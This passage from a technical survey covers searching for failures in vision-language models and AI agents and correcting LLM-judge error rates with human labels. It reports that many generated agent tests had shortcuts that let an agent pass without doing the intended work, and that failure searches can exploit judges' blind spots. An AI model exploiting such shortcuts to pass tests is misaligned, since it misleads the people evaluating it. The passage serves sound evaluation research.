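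*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, March 2026) includes people in its search loop. The search looks for failures in a target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and borrows from *fuzzing*, which tests software with large numbers of varied inputs. The questioner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes questions about COCO photographs to test 24 abilities, such as counting and reading text. It varies the questions in eight ways, for example by adding a negation or a misleading assumption.

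GPT-4o judges each answer five times, labelling it correct, incorrect or unanswerable and reporting its confidence. The system accepts the majority label if at least four of the five runs agree and each of those runs reports a confidence of at least 0.90. A person decides the remaining cases. A question scores 1 if the answer is incorrect, 0 if it is correct and −1 if the question is unanswerable. For each image and ability, the researchers train the questioner to prefer the highest-scoring question over the lowest-scoring one.

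GPT-4o's labels matched human labels on 88.1% of the high-confidence cases and 61.1% of the low-confidence ones, so the rule sends the harder cases to people. But it lets through mistakes that GPT-4o makes confidently and repeatedly, which are the ones a search can exploit. Suppose GPT-4o's recall and specificity on the high-confidence cases were both 0.88. If the target erred on 13% of the questions, nearly half of the failures GPT-4o reported would be false.

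People also labelled the answers in the final evaluation, so GPT-4o's false alarms can't inflate the results. Over four rounds of training, the target's error rate rose from 13.4% to 34.5%. This is stronger evidence of real failures than the rise Jain and colleagues measured with Gemini, although human annotators make mistakes too.

The paper's comparison with other question generators lists the 34.5% error rate as GPT-4o's. But in another experiment in the paper, GPT-4o answered 83.9% of the trained generator's questions correctly, so the 34.5% figure is probably the Qwen target's.

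The questions were also hard for models that had played no part in training. Accuracy was 78.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 67.5% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, again according to human labels. Recurring failures included errors on counts above five and a tendency to answer "yes". Xu and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the questions then kept getting harder for the target but not for the other models.

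GPT-4o, the judge, did best of the five models tested on these questions, even though Qwen3-VL-32B is newer. One possible reason is that the search received no reward when GPT-4o misread an image in the same way as the target, so it learned to avoid GPT-4o's own weaknesses. The search may also have found weaknesses that Qwen3-VL shares with the older Qwen target. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the first is right, human labels in the final evaluation would not correct the problem, because they only show whether the reported failures are real and can't reveal the ones the search avoided.

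### When one model writes the questions and grades the answers

Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026), in *VisionPsy-Nano*, gave a single model nearly every role. They were improving a vision-language model with 460 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone. A much larger teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, searched for its weaknesses in a loop:

1. The system picks images, favouring sources on which the small model has recently failed.
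2. The teacher writes up to four questions about each image, with the answers it expects.
3. The small model answers, and the teacher grades the answers while looking at the image.
4. The teacher rewrites a catalogue of weaknesses based on up to 40 recent failures, and uses it to plan the next questions.

This loop has no trained questioner, but the teacher's verdicts still affect what it samples. The loop spreads 35% of its sampling evenly over the sources and weights the rest by each source's failure rate so far. If the teacher wrongly rejects many answers about receipts, the loop will sample more receipts and the catalogue will list receipts as a weakness.

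The teacher model both writes the questions and grades the answers, so one misreading can affect both. If the teacher reads a price as 39 when it is 35, it will expect the wrong answer and probably reject the right one. If the small model also reads 39, the teacher will accept the error. The teacher receives an existing question and answer for each image, which may prevent some of these mistakes, but its new questions usually go beyond them.

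Over 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers and marked 78.3% as failures or partial failures. Most of these are probably real, because the teacher has almost 60 times as many parameters as the model it was testing. Even if the teacher wrongly flagged 20% of good answers and caught only 90% of real failures, 83% of all the answers would be real failures and 96% of its flags would be correct. Relying on the teacher's grades would be far riskier if the tested model were as capable as the teacher.

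The later training also gives some indirect support. Training specialised versions of the small model on data aimed at its diagnosed weaknesses raised its document-reading score from 70.9 to 72.5, while the best version trained on the same amount of random data scored 70.3. But this training started from failures with trusted answers, so it doesn't directly test the teacher's grades on its own questions.

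Missed errors are the greater concern. Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that the loop is "bounded by the teacher" and suggest using several teachers in future. The loop found 24 kinds of weakness that the researchers had not listed at the start, all in the first 51 rounds. The next 10,872 graded answers added none. The researchers take this as a sign that the catalogue was nearly complete, but the same thing would happen if the teacher couldn't detect the remaining weaknesses.

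### Letting a program decide

A search avoids these problems if a program can check whether the target succeeded. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (November 2026) built such a search for AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by editing files, running programs or using websites. Each test has a working environment, an instruction, a reference solution and a checker, which is usually a program. If the task is to save a report, for instance, the checker can look for the file and inspect its contents.

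Before the system uses a test, the test's checker must pass the reference solution and fail an agent that does nothing. A separate model session then compares the instruction with the checker.

The second check was essential. In 1,451 rounds of building tests, the two runs rejected 349 candidates, and the reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed them. The most common fault, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work, which causes a test to miss failures. In 255 rounds, the checker required something the instruction didn't mention, which causes false alarms. A search rewarded for failures would favor tests that produce false alarms if nobody removed them.

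The search therefore still relies on model judgment, but mostly in creating the tests rather than judging each answer, and a person can inspect the tests once. The reviewer may still have missed some of the builder's mistakes, because both used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models also explained each failure and grouped similar ones. Two people checked the descriptions assigned to 30 failures. They accepted 90.0% of them on average, and they rejected 83.3% of similar but incorrect descriptions.

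Huang and colleagues also tested the explanations by building new tasks that should trigger the same error in a different setting. For 48 of the 119 explanations, the error did not recur in any of at least three new tasks. For another 20, it recurred in at least two-thirds of them, and the rest had mixed results or too few tests. A real failure therefore often doesn't show a general weakness. A tester could apply the same check to images by asking about hidden chairs in new rooms.

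Visual questions about ordinary photographs rarely have a program that can check the answer, but testers can construct images for which the answer is known:

- **Rendered scenes.** A program that places five chairs in a virtual room knows their number, colours and positions. It can also draw charts from known data and documents from known text.
- **Transformed photographs.** Flipping a photograph from left to right doesn't change the number of chairs. If the target counts four in one version and five in the other, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct number.
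- **Edited pairs.** If an editor removes one chair from a photograph, the correct count should fall by one. This works only if the editor removes the whole chair and changes nothing else.
- **Staged photographs.** A photographer can put a cup on a table and then under it, and record which is which.

Testing a model on photographs with known arrangements of objects is worth the effort because it can reveal serious failures that other tests miss. Qi and Wang retrained their target model on its verified failures, which raised its accuracy on spatial questions about ordinary photographs from 66.7% to 96.8%. They then tested it on What'sUp, a set of staged photographs of paired objects. On yes/no questions about one object under another, the original model was right for 84.5% of the photographs and the retrained model for only 26.4%.

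The main drawback is a lack of realism. Xu and colleagues note that tests built from templates and synthetic objects transfer poorly to real images. Staged photographs are real but take time to make, so they cover few objects and settings. Flipped photographs are realistic and easy to make, but they reveal only inconsistent answers. All these methods also limit which questions a test can include. For example, a program that places a dog in an image can check answers about the dog's position, but not about whether it looks frightened.

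A search can also exploit constructed tests. If the renderer puts a fifth chair entirely behind a table, the stored answer is five, but anyone looking at the picture would count four. A search rewarded for failures will find many such scenes unless the tester requires some minimum portion of each chair to be visible.

A tester can combine the approaches by using rendered scenes for the reward and photographs for confirmation. Suppose the search finds that the target miscounts half-hidden chairs in 60% of rendered rooms. The tester can then collect a few hundred photographs with half-hidden chairs and have people count the chairs. If the target also miscounts in about 60% of the photographs, the weakness is real and common. If it miscounts in only 5%, the search has mostly found a difficulty with rendered images.

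## Correcting judge verdicts with a small set of human labels

A tester can learn how far to trust a judge from a few hundred human labels, but only if they cover the right outputs. In the search with 2,000 errors among 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 6,500 outputs and accepts 93,500. The tester can estimate precision by labeling a sample of the flagged outputs, but estimating recall also requires labeling a sample of the accepted ones.

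The 400 missed errors make up 0.43% of the accepted outputs, so a random sample of 500 contains about two on average, and about 12% of such samples contain none. If people find two, the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. This range corresponds to between 45 and 1,340 missed errors, and a recall between 54% and 97%. Finding 50 missed errors would take about 11,700 checks, or 32 hours at ten seconds each.

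A sample with no errors is weak evidence too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, rechecked 40 of its verdicts and found no disagreement. It notes that the true disagreement rate could still be about 7%, too high to support a claimed error rate of around 0.5%. The second opinion also came from a model, which may have repeated the first one's mistakes. If a sample of 500 accepted outputs contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.6%, or about 560 missed errors.

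*Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows that recall and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong are two views of the same count. If p is the target's error rate and q the share of outputs that the judge flags, then

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = p × (1 − recall) / (1 − q).

A low share of errors among accepted outputs may therefore mean only that errors are rare. If 10% of the outputs were wrong, the same judge with the same recall would leave errors in 2.3% of the accepted outputs instead of 0.43%.

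### Choosing which outputs people check

A tester who suspects a blind spot can divide the accepted outputs into groups, or *strata*, and sample the suspect group more heavily. Suppose again that the judge misses 90% of the errors about half-hidden chairs. It then accepts 9,485 answers about such chairs, of which 270 (2.8%) are wrong, and about 84,000 other answers, of which 136 (0.16%) are wrong. A random sample of 500 accepted answers would contain one or two of these chair errors. A sample of 250 from each group should contain about seven, enough to suggest a pattern.

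To estimate the total number of missed errors, the tester multiplies each group's error rate by the group's size and adds the results. Treating the 500 as one random sample would give an estimate of about 1,400 missed errors, more than three times the true number. Even with the right weights, the standard error of the total falls only a little, from about 275 errors to 236, so the main benefit is learning about the suspect class.

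A tester who has no particular suspicion about where the errors are can use an unrelated second judge to choose which outputs to check. Suppose the second judge has the same error rates as the first and errs independently. It would flag 4,975 of the outputs that the first judge accepted, including 320 of the 400 errors that the first judge missed. A random sample of 500 flagged outputs would contain about 32 errors, compared with about two in a sample of 500 from all the accepted outputs.

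This works much less well if the judges miss the same errors. If the second judge catches only 100 of the 400, a sample of 500 disagreements contains about ten errors, and the other 300 are among outputs that both judges accepted. In Kohli's panel of nine text judges, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The tester should therefore save some labels for outputs that every judge accepted.

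### Prediction-powered inference

To estimate the target's overall error rate, a tester can combine the judge's many verdicts with a few human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to do this. For the search with a 2% error rate, it works as follows:

1. The judge checks all 100,000 outputs and flags 6.5% of them.
2. People label 1,000 outputs chosen at random. Suppose they find 20 errors, of which the judge flagged 16. It also flagged 49 of the 980 correct outputs.
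3. On these 1,000 outputs, the judge's flagged share is 6.5% and the true error rate is 2.0%, so the judge's figure is 4.5 points too high.
4. The tester subtracts 4.5 points from the judge's figure for all the outputs, which gives 2.0%.

The method needs no assumption about how the judge errs, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the search. Its 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's error / n + variance of its verdicts / N),

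where n is the number of labelled outputs and N the number with only a verdict. The judge's error is 1 for the 49 false alarms, −1 for the four misses and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 0.051. The interval is 2.0% ± 1.4 points.

With the 1,000 human labels alone, it would be 2.0% ± 0.9 points. Using the judge has made the estimate worse, because it made 53 mistakes on outputs that contained only 20 errors. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting how much the judge counts:

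estimate = human error rate + λ × (judge's share on all outputs − judge's share on labelled outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's verdicts. The best value here is about 0.24, which narrows the interval to ± 0.8 points. At that value, the judge's 100,000 verdicts add about as much information as 220 more human labels.

### Comparison with the Rogan-Gladen correction

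The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's recall and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both. Apart from a small adjustment for small samples, the variance of the estimated error rate p is

[q(1 − q)/N + p² × recall(1 − recall)/w + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/c] / J²,

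where w and c are the numbers of labelled outputs that are wrong and correct. In the 2% search, over 90% of this variance comes from the specificity term. When errors are rare, most of the labels should therefore go to correct outputs.

In simulations with 200 labels, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the judge's uncorrected figure rarely did.

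The next table compares the methods for 1,000 labels and 100,000 verdicts, using the judge with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. In the last row, people check 300 flagged and 700 accepted outputs, and the tester weights each group's error rate by the size of the group.

| Method | Interval when 2% of outputs are wrong | Interval when 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 0.9 points | ± 2.8 points |
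| Original prediction-powered inference | ± 1.4 | ± 1.9 |
| Adjusted version | ± 0.8 | ± 1.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 1.9 | ± 2.4 |
| 300 flagged and 700 accepted | ± 0.6 | ± 1.8 |

The last method does well because it uses more labels on the flagged outputs, where a random check is most informative. But its interval for the 2% search is only approximate, because the 700 accepted outputs would contain only about three errors.

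Rogan-Gladen does poorly here partly because it ignores how many errors people found in the random sample. Ignoring that number becomes an advantage when the labels come from a different search. Suppose the tester reuses labels from a search in which 30% of the outputs were wrong. The judge's flagged share was 2.5 points too low in that search, so prediction-powered inference would add 2.5 points to the 6.5% flagged in the new search and estimate 9%. Rogan-Gladen would still estimate 2%.

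This requires the judge's recall and specificity to be the same in both searches, but hidden chairs or a new target model can change them. When comparing two targets, Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in the judge's J between them, with a confidence interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that can use different error rates for different groups of outputs.

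*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also works out when Rogan-Gladen gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels on a simple random sample. If recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs are wrong. When 2% of outputs are wrong, both must exceed about 98%. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

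### How many labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

They first show that the judge's verdicts can make n human labels worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. They then show that ρ² is at most one half under the condition on accuracy.

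For a judge better than chance, the second step follows from writing ρ² as

ρ² = [(recall − q) / (1 − q)] × [(precision − p) / (1 − p)].

The errors the judge misses count as mistakes for both the judge and the target. The judge's other mistakes are its false alarms, and the target's other mistakes are the errors the judge catches. So if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the target, it raises at least as many false alarms as it catches errors, and its precision is at most 50%. The first bracket can't exceed 1 and the second can't exceed the precision, so ρ² is at most one half.

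The judge in the 2% search meets the condition because it is less accurate than the target (94.7% against 98%). Its ρ² is 0.18, so combining its verdicts with 1,000 human labels gives at most the precision of about 1,220 human labels alone. In the 30% search, the judge is more accurate than the target (90.5% against 70%), and the same combination could match about 2,450 human labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested models on a multiple-choice exam and on chatbot answers. Yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and the gain was often far smaller. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

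The proof assumes that the estimate is right on average and that every output is equally likely to get a human label. Labeling 300 flagged and 700 accepted outputs breaks the second assumption, and in the 2% search those 1,000 labels are as useful as about 2,470 random ones. The limit also matters less when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than a strong target model.

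The limit applies to estimating an error rate, but a failure search also needs examples. In the search with a 2% error rate, people would have to check about 5,000 random outputs to find 100 real errors, but only about 400 flagged ones. A judge can therefore save most of the work of collecting failures, though it doesn't help much with measuring how common they are.

### Estimating missed errors from two judges' overlap

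Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the population. Software engineers have used this method, *capture-recapture*, since 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspectors missed (*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004)).

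With two judges, people first confirm which of the flagged outputs are real errors. The estimated total is then

errors found by judge 1 × errors found by judge 2 / errors found by both.

If two independent judges each find 1,600 of the 2,000 errors, they should have 1,280 in common, and the formula correctly estimates a total of 2,000. If the judges tend to miss the same errors and have 1,500 in common, the formula estimates 1,707. The judges have found 1,700 different errors between them, so the tester would conclude that seven remain, when there are 300.

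The confidence interval allows for chance in which errors the judges catch, but it assumes that they catch them independently, so it does not reflect any dependence between them. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the method to count infections recorded in two databases, includes a formula for the variance. The standard form of that formula gives an interval here of about 1,701 to 1,712.

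The same study also assumes that every case is equally likely to appear in each database. Errors violate this assumption because some are harder to detect, even when the two judges have nothing in common. Suppose both judges catch 10% of the 300 hidden-chair errors and 92% of the other 1,700, and are independent within each class. The formula then estimates about 1,760 errors, although there are 2,000.

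More judges can help to detect dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends at least three sources for this reason. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that the estimates were substantially too low with fewer than four inspectors. But errors that all the judges miss never appear in any overlap, however many judges there are, so the estimate is best treated as a rough minimum. A random sample checked by people avoids the problem because the judges' verdicts don't affect which outputs enter it.

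### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

A tester can ask people to check the outputs the judge is unsure about, instead of a sample. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to decide when a judge is sure enough. The judge compares two text answers and reports its confidence, and the system keeps the verdict only if that confidence is above a threshold.

They used about 500 human labels to set the threshold. They started with a very high threshold and lowered it step by step, each time calculating an upper limit on how often the judge disagreed with people on verdicts above it. They stopped before this limit exceeded the disagreement rate they were willing to accept. With 90% probability, the verdicts the system keeps agree with people at least as often as required.

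The judge's stated confidence was too high to be useful. Jung and colleagues instead prompted the judge five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with people.

The system starts with a cheap judge, passes low-confidence cases to stronger judges, and gives no verdict if the strongest judge's confidence is also low. On Chatbot Arena, it gave verdicts on 63% of the pairs and met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 trials. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on only about 78%. A tester could send the remaining 37% of pairs, those without a verdict, to people.

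Agreement with human labels is the wrong target for a failure search, because a judge that accepts everything can score highly when errors are rare. The tester could instead limit the share of errors among outputs the judge confidently accepts, but this takes more labels. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 0.5%, people would have to check about 600 of these outputs and find no errors.

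Confidence also fails to flag errors caused by a blind spot. If the encoder has lost all trace of the fifth chair, the judge's input resembles that from an ordinary picture of four chairs, and nothing in it would lower the judge's confidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a text study, a specialised judge made 84 errors with high confidence. Three language models then judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Passing these cases to a stronger model would probably not have corrected them. Some of these "errors" may be doubtful labels, since the scoring instructions may have pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another.

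*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence vision-language models state often differs from the probabilities they assign to their answers. Combining the two measures gave better estimates of whether an answer was right. A tester could also send cases to people when the measures disagree, but both may be high when the model is wrong because of a true blind spot, so some of the human checks should go to a random sample of confident verdicts.

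### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too. In *GenEval*, the benchmark for image generators, pairs of people agreed on 88% of images. If people err independently and at the same rate, 88% agreement implies each is wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 1.2% of the time.

Even such low rates of labeling error matter when real errors are rare. In a sample of 500 accepted outputs, one person with a 6% error rate would mark about 32 correct outputs as wrong, in addition to the two real errors. A majority vote of three people would still mark about six correct outputs as wrong. With those six, the tester would estimate 1,500 missed errors instead of 400, and a recall of 52% instead of 80%. Chair counts are probably easier to label than generated images, but a labeling error rate of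 even half a percent would double the apparent number of missed errors.

The remedy adds only a few minutes' work, because after one person has labelled the 500 outputs, others need to recheck only the 34 marked as wrong. This won't recover real errors that the first person overlooked, but at a 6% miss rate there will be very few. A chair half hidden behind a table is an exception, since people in a hurry may overlook it too. To check suspected blind spots, people need more time and an enlarged image, and they shouldn't see the judge's verdict first.

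The outputs that a judge passes to people are likely to be harder for people to label too. Jung and colleagues found that annotators agreed with the majority 90% of the time on pairs the system judged, but only 82% of the time on pairs it left undecided. Several people should therefore label each output that the judge passes on.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their result applies to any imperfect evaluator, including crowd workers hired to label cheaply. If the target is right 98% of the time and the workers 94%, the workers' labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed to estimate the target's error rate.

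Some disagreements have no right answer, such as whether a stool counts as a chair. These cases belong in a separate category, as in Qi and Wang's audit. Labeling them "right" or "wrong" would make the judge's measured recall and precision depend on how the annotators interpreted the question.
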